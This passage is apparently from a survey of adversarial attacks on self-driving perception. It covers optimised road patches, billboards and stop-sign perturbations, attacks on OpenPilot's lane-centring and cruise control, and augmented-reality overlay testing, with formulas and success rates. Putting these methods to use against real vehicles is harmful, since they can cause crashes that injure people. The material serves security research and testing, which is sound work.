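This kind of search is slow because every candidate needs a complete simulated drive. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, replaced most of the drives with a calculation. They recorded drives on the unaltered road, worked out where a flat pattern on the road would appear in each frame, and pasted coloured rectangles there. For a single rectangle of colour $x$, the resulting frame is

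$$I_f = (1 - V_f)\,\tilde I_f + V_f\,(C x + b),$$

where $\tilde I_f$ is the recorded frame, $V_f$ is 1 at pixels covered by the rectangle and 0 elsewhere, and $C$ and $b$ convert the painted colour into the colour that the camera records. Because the formula is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a small change in the rectangle would alter the steering, just as it does for an attack on a still image. This requires white-box access to the driving model, but it cut the number of simulator runs per scenario from 1,000 to 61.

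The recorded frames all come from a car on its normal course, but an attacked car leaves that course. Yang and colleagues therefore recorded two more drives, one with small random deviations to the left and one with them to the right. They optimised a pattern for the normal drive together with each of these in turn, and kept the better result. They tested the patterns in 40 scenarios, using a penalty scale on which a lane violation scores 2 points, hitting a vehicle or fixed object 6, and hitting a pedestrian 9. With five rectangles, the average penalty was 4.17 when they used only the normal drive and 6.65 when they used all three, compared with 4.73 for Bayesian optimisation. Using five or seven drives did not consistently raise the penalty further, so a few off-course views seem enough to counter much of the car's self-correction.

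The patterns also kept part of their effect in conditions Yang and colleagues had not optimised them for, with an average penalty of 5.26 in rain at noon and 4.37 at sunset. These averages can't be converted into crash rates, because they combine minor and serious infractions and depend partly on randomly placed traffic. On straight roads, the average fell from 4.86 to 3.00 without other cars and pedestrians.

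### Patterns computed along the vehicle's path

DeepManeuver, the method developed by von Stein and colleagues, includes the simulator in the optimisation. The researchers placed a billboard beside a virtual road in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. After each short step of the drive, the program recorded the new camera image and improved the billboard pattern $\eta$ by solving

$$\min_{\eta}\; L_1\big(N(x_n+\eta),\,\psi^*_n\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} L_2\big(N(x_t+\eta),\,\psi_t\big).$$

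Here $N$ is the driving network, $x_n$ the latest image and $\psi^*_n$ the steering the attacker wants next. The sum covers the earlier images $x_t$ and the steering $\psi_t$ the vehicle carried out at each one. Without the sum, a pattern improved for the latest position might no longer bring the vehicle there.

Von Stein and colleagues compared their method with DeepBillboard, an earlier method that computes the pattern once from images of a normal drive. For each combination of road, direction and billboard resolution, they generated 50 patterns with each method and ran each pattern ten times. The table gives the share of runs with the lowest-resolution billboards in which the vehicle left the road or crashed.

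| Road | Direction of attack | DeepBillboard | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Left | 0.6% | 26.4% |
| Straight | Right | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Right-hand bend | Left | 0.2% | 54.6% |
| Right-hand bend | Right | 47.2% | 100% |
| Left-hand bend | Left | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| Left-hand bend | Right | 67.6% | 85.6% |

Across all three resolutions, the average success rate was 26% for DeepBillboard and 47% for DeepManeuver, a difference of 20.7 percentage points. However, DeepManeuver did worse when trying to push the vehicle left on the right-hand bend with the highest-resolution billboards, succeeding in 3.4% of runs compared with 17.6% for DeepBillboard.

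The direction of the attack mattered more than the method in several cases. The training track had five right-hand bends and one left-hand bend, and von Stein and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to right turns. The network was a version of NVIDIA's 2016 design, trained only until it could drive consistently on a single track. The researchers expect lower success rates against a better network, so the 47% is best used to compare methods on a weak target.

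The original DeepBillboard study reported a stronger effect, with an average steering error of 8.8 degrees. In that study, the vehicle did not act on the network's output, so it stayed close to the course for which the pattern had been computed. Von Stein and colleagues had to rewrite DeepBillboard because no working code was available, which may explain some of the difference.

Sato and colleagues also modelled the vehicle's movement, but they attacked a system that people use on real roads: OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software for more than 80 car models. Its lane-centring function detects the lane lines with a neural network, computes a path between them and steers along it. The attack used a large patch on the road surface that resembled dirt and left the real lane lines visible.

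A full simulator would have been too slow for the thousands of steps in the optimisation, so Sato and colleagues built a simpler loop from real driving recordings:

1. They transformed each recorded frame into a view from above and added the current version of the patch.
2. They fed the resulting steering command into a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, to calculate where the car would go.
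3. They shifted and rotated the next frame to match that position, converted it back to the camera's view and gave it to OpenPilot.

The steering calculation is not differentiable, so the optimisation instead bent the path between the detected lane lines to one side. This made the controller steer that way.

The main test used 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the study's figure for a driver's average reaction time. The faintest version of the patch succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, and two versions that were more visible succeeded in all of them. Successful attacks took 0.89 to 0.90 seconds on average, so even a driver who reacted as soon as the car began to drift would usually be too late to keep it in its lane. Leaving the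 lane is much easier to cause than a collision, however, because a sideways shift of 0.285 m was enough on local roads.

The same study shows how much the motion model contributed. Sato and colleagues computed other patches with expectation over transformation, using random shifts and rotations of a single frame in place of the car's predicted path. At the shortest length tested, these patches succeeded in none of the scenarios, while patches computed with the motion model succeeded in 66%. At the longest length, the rates were 50% and 100%. Random views include many positions the car never reaches and may miss the sequence it follows.

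Sato and colleagues then ran OpenPilot in LGSVL, a full driving simulator, on one highway scene and one local road scene. In each scene, they ran the car ten times from each of 18 starting positions. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all 360 runs, but the runs covered only two scenes, each with one patch.

### Stop signs that the detector missed but the vehicle obeyed

Wang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the road-patch study, found the opposite for existing attacks on stop signs. They tested five combinations of attack and detector, using three published attacks that had performed well on individual frames. One was the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, adapted for use against detectors.

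They printed the altered signs at full size, set them up beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m away. For each of nine distance ranges, they calculated how often the detector found the sign. They then simulated a complete modular driving stack in SVL (also called LGSVL) and randomly deleted sign detections according to the measured rates. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, no attack made the vehicle cross the stop line, although the most successful attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector.

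To stop in time, a vehicle must start braking at least $v^2/2a$ away, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its deceleration. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², this distance is about 10 m at 25 mph, 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph. The table shows how often YOLOv5 detected a clean sign, a sign with the original attack against that detector, and a sign with SysAdv, the improved attack that Wang and colleagues later developed.

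| Distance | Clean sign | Original attack | SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |

The original attack hid the sign well beyond 30 m, where the vehicle did not yet need to brake. At 20 to 25 m, the detector found the sign in 88% of frames, so the tracker was following it before the vehicle reached its braking distance.

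The tracker accounts for only part of the gap between the detector results and the driving results, because the 71.2% attack success rate is inflated. It is a plain average over nine distance ranges for YOLOv2, and it counts every miss beyond 20 m as a success for the attack, even though YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign at those distances. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

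SysAdv changes which views the attacker optimises for. Earlier attacks sampled the sign's size uniformly from a chosen range. But a sign's width in pixels, $w$, is inversely proportional to its distance, and a car at constant speed covers the same distance between any two consecutive frames. The number of frames in which the sign has a given width is therefore proportional to $1/w^2$. Four times as many frames show the sign at about 40 pixels wide as at about 80, so uniform sampling gives too much weight to close views. Wang and colleagues sampled sizes in the correct proportion. They also left out views closer than the braking distance, where the car would detect the sign too late to stop for it, and views too distant for the detector to find even a clean sign.

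With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70% of runs. Correcting the sampling alone raised it to 20%, and restricting the distances alone raised it to 28%. Against YOLOv5, the improved attack caused violations in every run at 35 mph and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. At 25 mph it caused violations in only 10% of runs, even after a further adjustment, because the vehicle could wait until about 10 m away to brake. Each percentage comes from ten runs.

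Further tests by Wang and colleagues limit their finding that earlier attacks have no effect on driving. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², a vehicle at 35 mph needs about 36 m to stop. Under that condition, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. Some of these violations may be due to the detector's limited range, since it found the clean sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 m. In pedestrian tests, an earlier attack that uses a patterned T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs on average when unmodified, and in 82% with SysAdv. The researchers pasted the T-shirt patterns into recordings instead of printing them. The finding of no effect therefore applies to stop signs and to vehicles that can brake hard. It does not show how production cars respond to altered signs, which a later section covers.

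### Agents whose controllers overruled the network

The controller can protect an end-to-end agent the way the tracker protects a modular stack. In a November 2025 study, Wong and colleagues attacked three end-to-end agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing the agents' code. They placed patches on a straight road and at a right turn in one CARLA town, and tried to make each agent stop or steer wrongly.

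The stopping attack worked on all three models, but on TCP it worked only after the researchers adjusted the patch for how its colours and resolution appear in the simulator's camera. A patch computed without this step had no effect, and neither did random noise.

At first, every steering attack failed. On the straight road, the patch made TCP's network predict a path to the left, but the GPS rule overrode the prediction. When Wong and colleagues switched the rule off, the same attack made the vehicle leave its lane. NEAT kept following the right turn even without its rule, probably because the PID controller smoothed out the error.

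To separate these effects, Wong and colleagues bypassed the networks and set the predicted direction to a constant left turn. Both vehicles stayed in their lanes with the GPS rules on and left them with the rules off. So NEAT's PID controller could correct for the moderate error caused by the patch but not for a large, constant one. They also calculated from the town's routes that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of locations.

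The GPS rule is a useful check on direction, but a path that is too short can still point the right way, which may explain why the rule did not prevent the stopping attacks. The rule also needs a reliable GPS position and a planned route. It tolerates deviations below a set limit, and the study did not test whether an attacker who knew the limit could stay below it.

### What simulation leaves out

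Most of these simulations omit the recording of a real surface by a real camera, the step that defeated many of the printed patterns in the previous section. Boloor and colleagues' lines existed only as computer graphics. Von Stein and colleagues pasted the billboard patterns into the camera image, as Yang and colleagues did during optimisation. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight bleached their patches, so they switched off lighting effects on them. This let them study the agents' controllers separately, but the stopping attacks therefore worked with patches that looked almost the same in any light.

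Wang and colleagues did include printing and a camera, but their simulated vehicle never processed an image of the altered sign. Their simulation deleted detections at random within each distance range, which treats misses as independent. If real misses come in longer runs, as the first calculation in this section suggests, the tracker would lose the sign more often, and the violation rates they reported may be too low.

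Simulated vehicles can also lack safety functions that real cars have. Sato and colleagues therefore drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot towards cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. The car hit them in all ten attacked runs and in none of ten normal runs. Its collision warning sounded in five of the attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. These runs used no patch on the road. Instead, the researchers fed the errors from their simulation into the software at the output of the lane-detection network. In a separate test, they had photographed a printed patch on a 1:12 scale model road with OpenPilot's own camera, and the software's steering command was within 5% of their prediction. Each test covered part of the attack, but in neither did a moving car respond to a patch seen through its own camera. Sato and colleagues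 had no private test site, and OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph.

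## How augmented reality places an attack in a real vehicle's camera feed

In an overlay test, software draws an attack pattern into a real vehicle's camera images, and the vehicle steers and brakes in response. Nobody has to print the pattern or stand near a vehicle that may fail to stop.

Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2021), in *World-in-the-Loop Simulation for Autonomous Systems Validation*, describe a general version of the method for robots. They run the same test in a simulator and in the real world at the same time. They convert the sensor readings from both so that they fit together, filter out what the test does not need, and merge the rest. In one example, a real drone flies towards an orange gate that exists only in the simulator, so hitting the gate does no damage. A colour filter removes everything except the gate from the simulated image, and the merging step lays the gate over the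 real camera picture.

Two later systems apply the idea to ground vehicles. Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-on-Wheels*, added virtual pedestrians, cars and obstacles to the camera images of a two-seat electric car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, added virtual obstacles to the camera images of a small model car. Neither group used adversarial patterns, but a virtual board with such a pattern would be added to the images in the same way.

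### From the real frame to the altered one

After the camera records a frame, the software needs the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, at the moment of capture. Outdoors, Shen and colleagues obtained it from inertial sensors and a high-precision satellite receiver. Lambertenghi and colleagues worked indoors, where four infrared cameras tracked reflective markers on the car about 100 times a second. Their measurements of a known 240 mm distance were off by an average of 0.4 mm.

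Given the pose, the software calculates where each point of the virtual object belongs in the image:

$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\end{pmatrix} = Q\,(P-C), \qquad u = c_x + \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = c_y + \frac{fY}{Z}.$$

$P$ is the point's position in the world and $C$ is the camera's. The rotation matrix $Q$ converts world directions into directions relative to the camera, so $X$ is the distance to the right of the camera, $Y$ the distance below it and $Z$ the distance ahead. The focal length in pixels is $f$, the centre of the image is at $(c_x, c_y)$, and the point appears at pixel $(u, v)$. With $f = 1200$, a board 0.75 m wide, 10 m ahead and 3 m to the right, extends from 315 to 405 pixels right of centre. At 40 m ahead, it is 22.5 pixels wide and its middle is 90 pixels right of centre.

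For a flat board, the software only has to project the four corners this way. A homography, a 3 by 3 matrix $H$, then gives the position of every other point:

$$\lambda\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix} = H\begin{pmatrix}p\\q\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $(p, q)$ is a position on the flat pattern, and $\lambda$ is a scale factor that drops out when the first two rows are divided by the third. The matrix has eight independent numbers, which are determined by the eight pixel coordinates of the four corners. Wong and colleagues placed their patches in simulated camera images by projecting the corners in much the same way. They also projected a mask marking the pixels that the patch covered, and discarded any points behind the camera.

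A real object may stand between the camera and the virtual one. Shen and colleagues' car had a stereo camera, which estimates distance from the difference between two views. At each pixel, their software compared the measured distance with that of the virtual object and kept whichever was nearer. This becomes less reliable with distance, because an error of $\Delta d$ pixels in matching the two views causes a distance error of about

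$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2\,\Delta d}{fB},$$

where $B$ is the spacing between the lenses. With lenses 12 cm apart and a matching error of half a pixel, the distance is off by about 0.35 m at 10 m, but by 5.6 m at 40 m. At the longer range, the software could easily draw a virtual sign over a real car that should partly hide it.

The virtual object also needs plausible lighting. Shen and colleagues estimated the sun and sky from the weather, the time of day and the car's location, and calculated the brightness of each surface point as

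$$L = L_a + L_s\, f_r\,(\omega_s \cdot n).$$

$L_a$ is light from the sky and $L_s$ is direct sunlight. The reflectance $f_r$ depends on the surface's colour and gloss. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the sun's direction, $\omega_s$, and the direction the surface faces, $n$, so a surface is brightest when it faces the sun directly. The software also worked out which points the sun could not reach and drew shadows there.

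It then blends the rendered picture $R$ with the real frame $I$, pixel by pixel:

$$I' = aR + (1-a)I.$$

$I'$ is the altered frame, and $a$ is the opacity of the virtual object at that pixel. Where $a$ is 1, only the object is visible, and where it is 0, the real frame is unchanged. Where the edge of a virtual board covers half a pixel, $a$ is 0.5, so a board brightness of 200 and a background brightness of 100 give 150. Yang and colleagues used a formula of the same form to paint rectangles into recorded frames, but an overlay system has to apply it while the vehicle is moving.

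Finally, the system passes the altered frame to the driving software in the camera's usual format. The software calculates a command, the vehicle carries it out, and the next frame shows the scene from the vehicle's new position. If the driving software also uses other sensors, the test may have to alter their readings too. Lambertenghi and colleagues added virtual obstacles to the distance images from their car's LiDAR (a laser-based distance sensor) by keeping the smaller of the real and simulated distances at each pixel. Without this step, a virtual pedestrian would appear in the camera feed but not in the LiDAR data. A virtual sticker on a real sign would not need it.

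A car cannot touch a virtual object, so Shen and colleagues counted a collision when the car's outline overlapped the object's. They drove on a closed track, with a safety driver at the wheel and a lookout outside, because a car that swerves around a virtual pedestrian can hit real people or objects.

### Errors of timing and position

If the software draws the pattern using an outdated pose, the pattern appears at the wrong size and in the wrong place. For a vehicle moving at speed $v$ and turning at rate $\omega$, a delay of $\tau$ between the pose and the frame produces roughly these errors:

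$$\text{size error} \approx \frac{v\tau}{Z}, \qquad \text{sideways shift} \approx f\tan(\omega\tau).$$

Suppose the pose is 50 ms old and the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. The vehicle has moved 0.5 m since the pose was measured, so the software draws the board as if it were 10 m away when it is 9.5 m away. The board appears 90 pixels wide instead of 94.7, about 5% too small. If the vehicle is also turning at 20 degrees per second, it turns 1 degree in that time, which shifts the overlay by about 21 pixels when $f = 1200$.

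The 21-pixel shift does more harm than the size error. It is almost a quarter of the board's width at 10 m and nearly the whole width at 40 m, where the size error is only about 1%. A free-standing virtual board still looks like a board when it is shifted this far, but a virtual sticker on a real stop sign may end up off the sign altogether. A sticker 10 cm wide is only 12 pixels wide at 10 m, so the shift moves it by almost twice its width.

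Errors in the estimated pose also shift the overlay. If the heading is wrong by half a degree, the overlay shifts by about 10 pixels at any distance, which is 12% of the board's width at 10 m and 47% at 40 m. An error of 5 cm in the camera's sideways position shifts the overlay by 7% of the board's width at both distances. For distant signs, an accurate heading is therefore more important than an accurate position.

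Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how well their virtual obstacles lined up with real ones in the same positions. They used intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and the 90-pixel-wide board in the example above would score 0.62 if shifted by 21 pixels.

| Distance | One obstacle, in the centre | Two obstacles, side by side |
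|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 m | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 1.2 m | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 1.6 m | 0.68 | 0.29 |

If sideways shift were the only error, a score of 0.29 would mean the outlines were more than half a width apart. The tracking system is an unlikely cause of the error because it was accurate to less than a millimetre. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect lens distortion and imperfect calibration, which affect the edges of the picture most. The projection equation above assumes a lens without distortion, so an overlay system has to correct for the real lens separately. Accuracy near the edge matters for attack tests because a roadside sign moves towards the edge of the picture as the vehicle approaches.

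A system that uses the pose from the moment of capture can draw the pattern in exactly the right place but still deliver the frame late because of processing time. On Shen and colleagues' car, drawing the virtual objects took 71.5 of the 388 ms between camera and command when an end-to-end network controlled the brakes, and 98.4 of 455 ms with a modular stack. Handling the camera stream and passing messages between programs took more than 200 ms in both cases. With the modular stack, the car drove at only 2 m/s, so it moved about 0.2 m during the 98.4 ms of drawing. At 10 m/s it would move about 1 m, enough to make it stop just past a line instead of just before it.

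This delay affects the real background as well as the overlay, so the vehicle reacts late to everything. To avoid blaming the attack for a late reaction, researchers can repeat the run with the overlay system on but a plain board in place of the pattern. Shen and colleagues trained their end-to-end network to output a braking command for 0.2 seconds ahead, to make up for the delay.

A slow overlay system can also reduce the frame rate, which changes how a tracker behaves. Shen and colleagues' system delivered at least 10 frames per second. At 10 frames per second, a tracker that drops an object after six missed frames would take 0.6 seconds to do so, compared with 0.3 seconds at 20 frames per second. The pattern would have to hide a sign for twice as long, so the test could make the attack look weaker than it is. The overlay system only has to keep up with the driving software. Hildebrandt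 and Elbaum's system produced 17 combined readings a second, far fewer than the 60 frames from the drone's camera, but enough for perception software that ran 5 to 15 times a second.

### What stays real and what the method skips

An overlay test keeps the real background, with its clutter, shadows and changing light, and the real vehicle, with its tyres, suspension and actuator delays. It also keeps most of the camera's noise, because most pixels still come from the sensor. Full simulation and vehicle-in-the-loop tests that replace the entire camera image keep fewer of these real conditions.

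| Type of test | Background in the image | Attack pattern in the image | Vehicle's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Rendered | Rendered | Calculated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop, whole image replaced | Rendered | Rendered | Real |
| Overlay | Real | Rendered | Real |
| Printed pattern | Real | Real | Real |

An augmented-reality overlay skips the printing, glare and blur that would change a physical pattern before it became pixels. A large white board beside the road might also make the camera reduce its exposure, which an overlay cannot do. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' system, compression affected only the real part of the image, because the car sent its frames as JPEG files to a separate computer, which then added the virtual obstacles.

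All these omissions can make an attack look stronger than it would be on the road. Kurakin and colleagues' attacks became less effective when printed and photographed, a loss that an overlay would have avoided. The rendering formula may imitate sunlight on a board, but it does not reproduce the errors of a particular printer or camera. Wong and colleagues found small colour differences between the source image and the patch in the camera view even in CARLA, with lighting effects on the patches switched off.

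Researchers can simulate some of the printing and camera effects that an overlay leaves out. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes attacks that use images on a screen, and a network called SIT-Net that imitates how a camera changes the colours and contrast of a displayed image. An overlay system could apply a similar model to the pattern before blending, then add blur and sensor noise. It could also use photographs of the printed pattern instead of the original file. The accuracy of these corrections would depend on the measurements behind them, which researchers would have to repeat for each printer and camera.

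Misregistration usually makes an attack look weaker. A patch that drifts across a sign, or appears at the wrong size, no longer matches the views for which the attacker optimised it. Expectation over transformation helps if the attacker included shifts of that size, but a patch designed for one exact position may fail in the overlay and work when printed. Jitter can also make an attack look stronger, because a tracker may lose a virtual stop sign that jumps between frames, whatever pattern it carries. Testing a plain virtual sign under the same conditions would show whether jitter alone causes the loss.

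If an overlay lines up well and the attack still fails, a printed version would probably fail too, since printing and photographing the pattern would only weaken it further. A successful overlay attack shows that the error it causes can carry through the tracker, the controller and the vehicle's mechanics, but confirming that a printed version works still requires printing the pattern and filming it with the same camera.

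### Comparison with full simulation and whole-image replacement

The reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on a real vehicle. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users as causes. Using a real vehicle in the loop removes the error in vehicle dynamics. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that their simulated car turned left with a radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. This error necessarily disappeared when they used the real car and copied its position into the simulator.

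A test that replaces the whole image still gives the driving software a computer-generated picture. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni et al., 2026) describes a recent system of this type. Small robots drive around a laboratory, and software continually updates the position of each robot's virtual counterpart in the CARLA simulator to match. Each robot acts on readings from its counterpart's virtual camera and LiDAR. This allows tests on virtual city streets with many virtual cars, which would not fit in a laboratory. But an adversarial pattern in such a test would appear against a rendered background, so the network might respond differently than it would on a real street.

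Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the methods on the same car, using ordinary obstacles. They tested an end-to-end network that drove using camera images and a modular stack that detected obstacles with LiDAR. On an easy course, neither system failed in any type of test. The table shows how often the car left the road or hit an obstacle in the cases where the methods disagreed.

| System and setting | Full simulation | Whole image replaced | Overlay | Real obstacles |
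|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR stack, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The overlay tests produced the same number of failures as the real ones each time. Full simulation produced failures that did not happen in reality and missed others that did. The camera network was trained on real images of one room, so the rendered version of that room differed from its training data. In the second room, the network made mistakes because of the real background but not the simpler rendered one. When the researchers gave the LiDAR stack's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the stack completed every run, both in reality and in simulation, so they attributed its earlier failures to perception.

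These are small samples from a model car, and Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's graphics, which were not photorealistic, may have widened the gap. Their measure of image quality also favours overlays, because most of an overlay frame is a real photograph and would score well even if the virtual object looked poor. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, frames with virtual obstacles scored 0.93 against real frames, and fully rendered ones scored 0.21. None of these comparisons tested whether overlays reproduce exact colours and fine detail, which matter more for an adversarial pattern than for an obstacle that only has to look solid and stand in the right place.

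Shen and colleagues compared virtual and real obstacles on a full-size track vehicle. The modular stack stopped without a collision in both cases, but with the virtual obstacle the car stopped on average 1.09 m from where it had stopped with the real one. Some of this difference may be due to changes in cloud and light while the researchers set up the real objects. Even so, researchers would need many repeated runs to show that an adversarial pattern had moved the stopping point by less than a metre.

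### A test method and a different threat

An overlay test draws a pattern directly into a car's camera feed to estimate what a physical pattern, such as a sticker on a sign, might do. A roadside attacker can't edit the feed this way.

An attacker who had broken into the camera feed would be a real threat, but would have little reason to draw a board in the correct perspective. They could erase a stop sign, repeat an old frame, or spread a faint change over the entire image. If they could also access the vehicle's control messages, they could send steering commands directly. An overlay test underestimates what such an attacker could do, because it limits the change to something that could physically exist in the scene.

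Some tests come closer to this second threat. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) applied a universal perturbation, a single change computed to work on many different images, to a moving vehicle's real camera images. They argue that only a test on a moving vehicle can reveal system-level failures.

*MetAdv* describes a platform with 23 attacks labeled "digital", which alter raw sensor data, and 10 labeled "physical", which cover objects with adversarial camouflage. One renderer draws the camouflage texture and CARLA's own renderer draws the unchanged background, so the "physical" attacks can run without any printed or painted object, although the platform also connects to real cars, including two Tesla models.

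## Experiments on real vehicles driving on altered camera images

A complete overlay test of an adversarial attack would draw a pattern into a moving vehicle's camera feed as if it stood in the scene, let the vehicle respond, and repeat the run with a plain board in the same place. Published tests of this kind seem to be rare. Some researchers have altered the pixels of a live feed without imitating an object in the scene, which shows whether a real vehicle acts on an altered image. Others have drawn convincing virtual objects into the feed without adversarial patterns, which shows how well an overlay can stand in for a real object.

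### A car that overestimated the distance ahead

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, came close to a complete test on a road car. They attacked adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The car, a 2020 Lexus NX, ran OpenPilot on an add-on device. In this white-box attack, the researchers modified the software on their own device to change each frame before it reached OpenPilot's neural network.

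The network estimates the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Lowering its confidence that a vehicle is there does not by itself change how the car drives, so Zhou and colleagues looked for image changes that raised the estimated distance. They confined the changes to the lead vehicle's outline in the image, and moved and resized them as that outline changed. This makes the attack resemble a virtual sticker on the vehicle, although the software did not draw an object in perspective. The changes were also very faint, with no pixel changing by more than about 4 brightness levels out of 255 in the researchers' simulations. Such a pattern might not work as a real sticker. With a similar limit on pixel changes, three of Xu and colleagues' six altered pictures were labeled correctly again after being printed and photographed.

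The effect of a distance error depends on the headway time, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. At 28 mph (12.5 m/s) and a distance of 20 m, the headway time is 1.6 seconds. If the network overestimates the distance by 16 m, the software calculates 2.9 seconds instead, and the car may keep its speed or even accelerate.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the attack with the Lexus parked 10 to 50 m behind another car. The attack changed the estimated distance by 16.2 m on average. They then drove on a real road while running two copies of the network, one on the clean frame and the other on the same frame with the attack added. The attacked copy's estimates were 15.3 m higher on average. The clean copy's estimates are an unusually good baseline because they come from the same view at the same moment. However, the attacked copy's output was only logged,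 so the test does not show how the car would have responded.

In a third test, the car did act on the altered images. The vehicle ahead was a PVC-pipe dummy with a picture of a car's rear on the back, moved by two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 m with its cruise speed set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed to about 5 mph and followed the dummy at a safe distance. With the attack, it kept going and hit the dummy, although the emergency braking system had activated. The warning came about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5 seconds Zhou and colleagues allow for a driver to react.

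This shows that altered images can make a real car collide, but not how often. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of runs or the impact speed, though the range of warning times implies more than one collision. The dummy may have made a collision more likely, because plastic pipe reflects radar much less than a metal car does.

On the real car, Zhou and colleagues compared the attack only with unaltered images. They tested random changes to the same part of the images in the CARLA simulator, where OpenPilot drove at 60 mph towards a slower vehicle. In 1,000 runs with each method, random changes caused collisions in 0.7% of runs and the optimised changes in all of them. The optimised attack began when the car was already close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it. When it began at a random moment instead, only 3.5% of runs ended in a collision.

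Those figures apply only if neither the driver nor a safety system intervenes. With a simulated driver and an emergency braking system that had its own unaltered camera, the collision rate fell from 100% to 48.7%. It was 82.6% when emergency braking was off or also used the altered images. These rates depend heavily on what the simulated driver notices. Without working emergency braking, a driver who could notice an average change of 1% in the displayed image reduced the rate to 20.4%.

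Altered images can help even an attacker who can send commands directly to the car. In the same simulations, false acceleration commands caused collisions in only 20.3% of runs when emergency braking was active, because the braking system still had a correct distance estimate and intervened. Altered images misled both cruise control and emergency braking if they used the same camera.

### Pixel changes, projected lines and network faults on a small robot

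In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) compared several types of attack on one vehicle, a small Yahboom X3 robot that followed a track at 1 to 2 m/s. A ResNet-18 network (a common design for image recognition) received the lower half of each camera image and predicted a target point on the road, and a simple controller steered towards it. The attacker had full knowledge of the network. The researchers did ten runs with each attack and ten with none. In each attack run, the robot drove normally for 5 seconds and then under attack for 8.

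The experiments measured steering deviation, the absolute difference between the steering command in each attacked frame and the average command in the unattacked runs. The table gives its mean and standard deviation in the robot's own command units, not degrees.

| Attack | What it changed | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – |
| FGSM | Pixels | 0.272 ± 0.113 | 21.1% |
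| PGD | Pixels | 0.419 ± 0.163 | 68.5% |
| Added noise | Pixels | 0.196 ± 0.048 | 1.2% |
| Synthetic road image | Whole frame | 0.342 ± 0.072 | 0.8% |
| Projected lane lines | Real road surface | 0.274 ± 0.125 | −4.0% |
| False steering target | Network's output | 0.723 ± 0.708 | 0.3% |
| Delayed frames | Timing | 0.067 ± 0.029 | 75.4% |
| Dropped frames | Timing | 0.083 ± 0.056 | 74.8% |

Both adversarial pixel attacks clearly changed the steering, but the changes to the image were large. The stated limit is about 57 brightness levels out of 255, compared with at most 16 in Kurakin and colleagues' printed pictures. The PGD result is also hard to interpret because much of the change may have been random noise. The attack started from a random point anywhere within the limit, and its ten steps together could move a pixel by only a tenth of the limit. Added noise alone produced a deviation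 of 0.196, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report a control with noise as strong as the PGD change.

PGD also took so long to compute that the robot's frame rate fell by 68.5%. The slowdown alone probably does not explain the steering error, because delaying or dropping frames reduced the frame rate even more and caused deviations below 0.1. But it may have made the error worse, because a wrong command lasts until the next frame can correct it. That takes about 0.03 seconds at 30 frames per second, and about 0.1 seconds after a drop of this size.

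The projected lane lines, which Nguyen and colleagues call a phantom attack, changed the steering about as much as FGSM did. A projector cast them onto the track in front of the robot, so the attack was physical and needed no access to the robot's software. The network may have worked as intended, following lines that looked real in the camera image.

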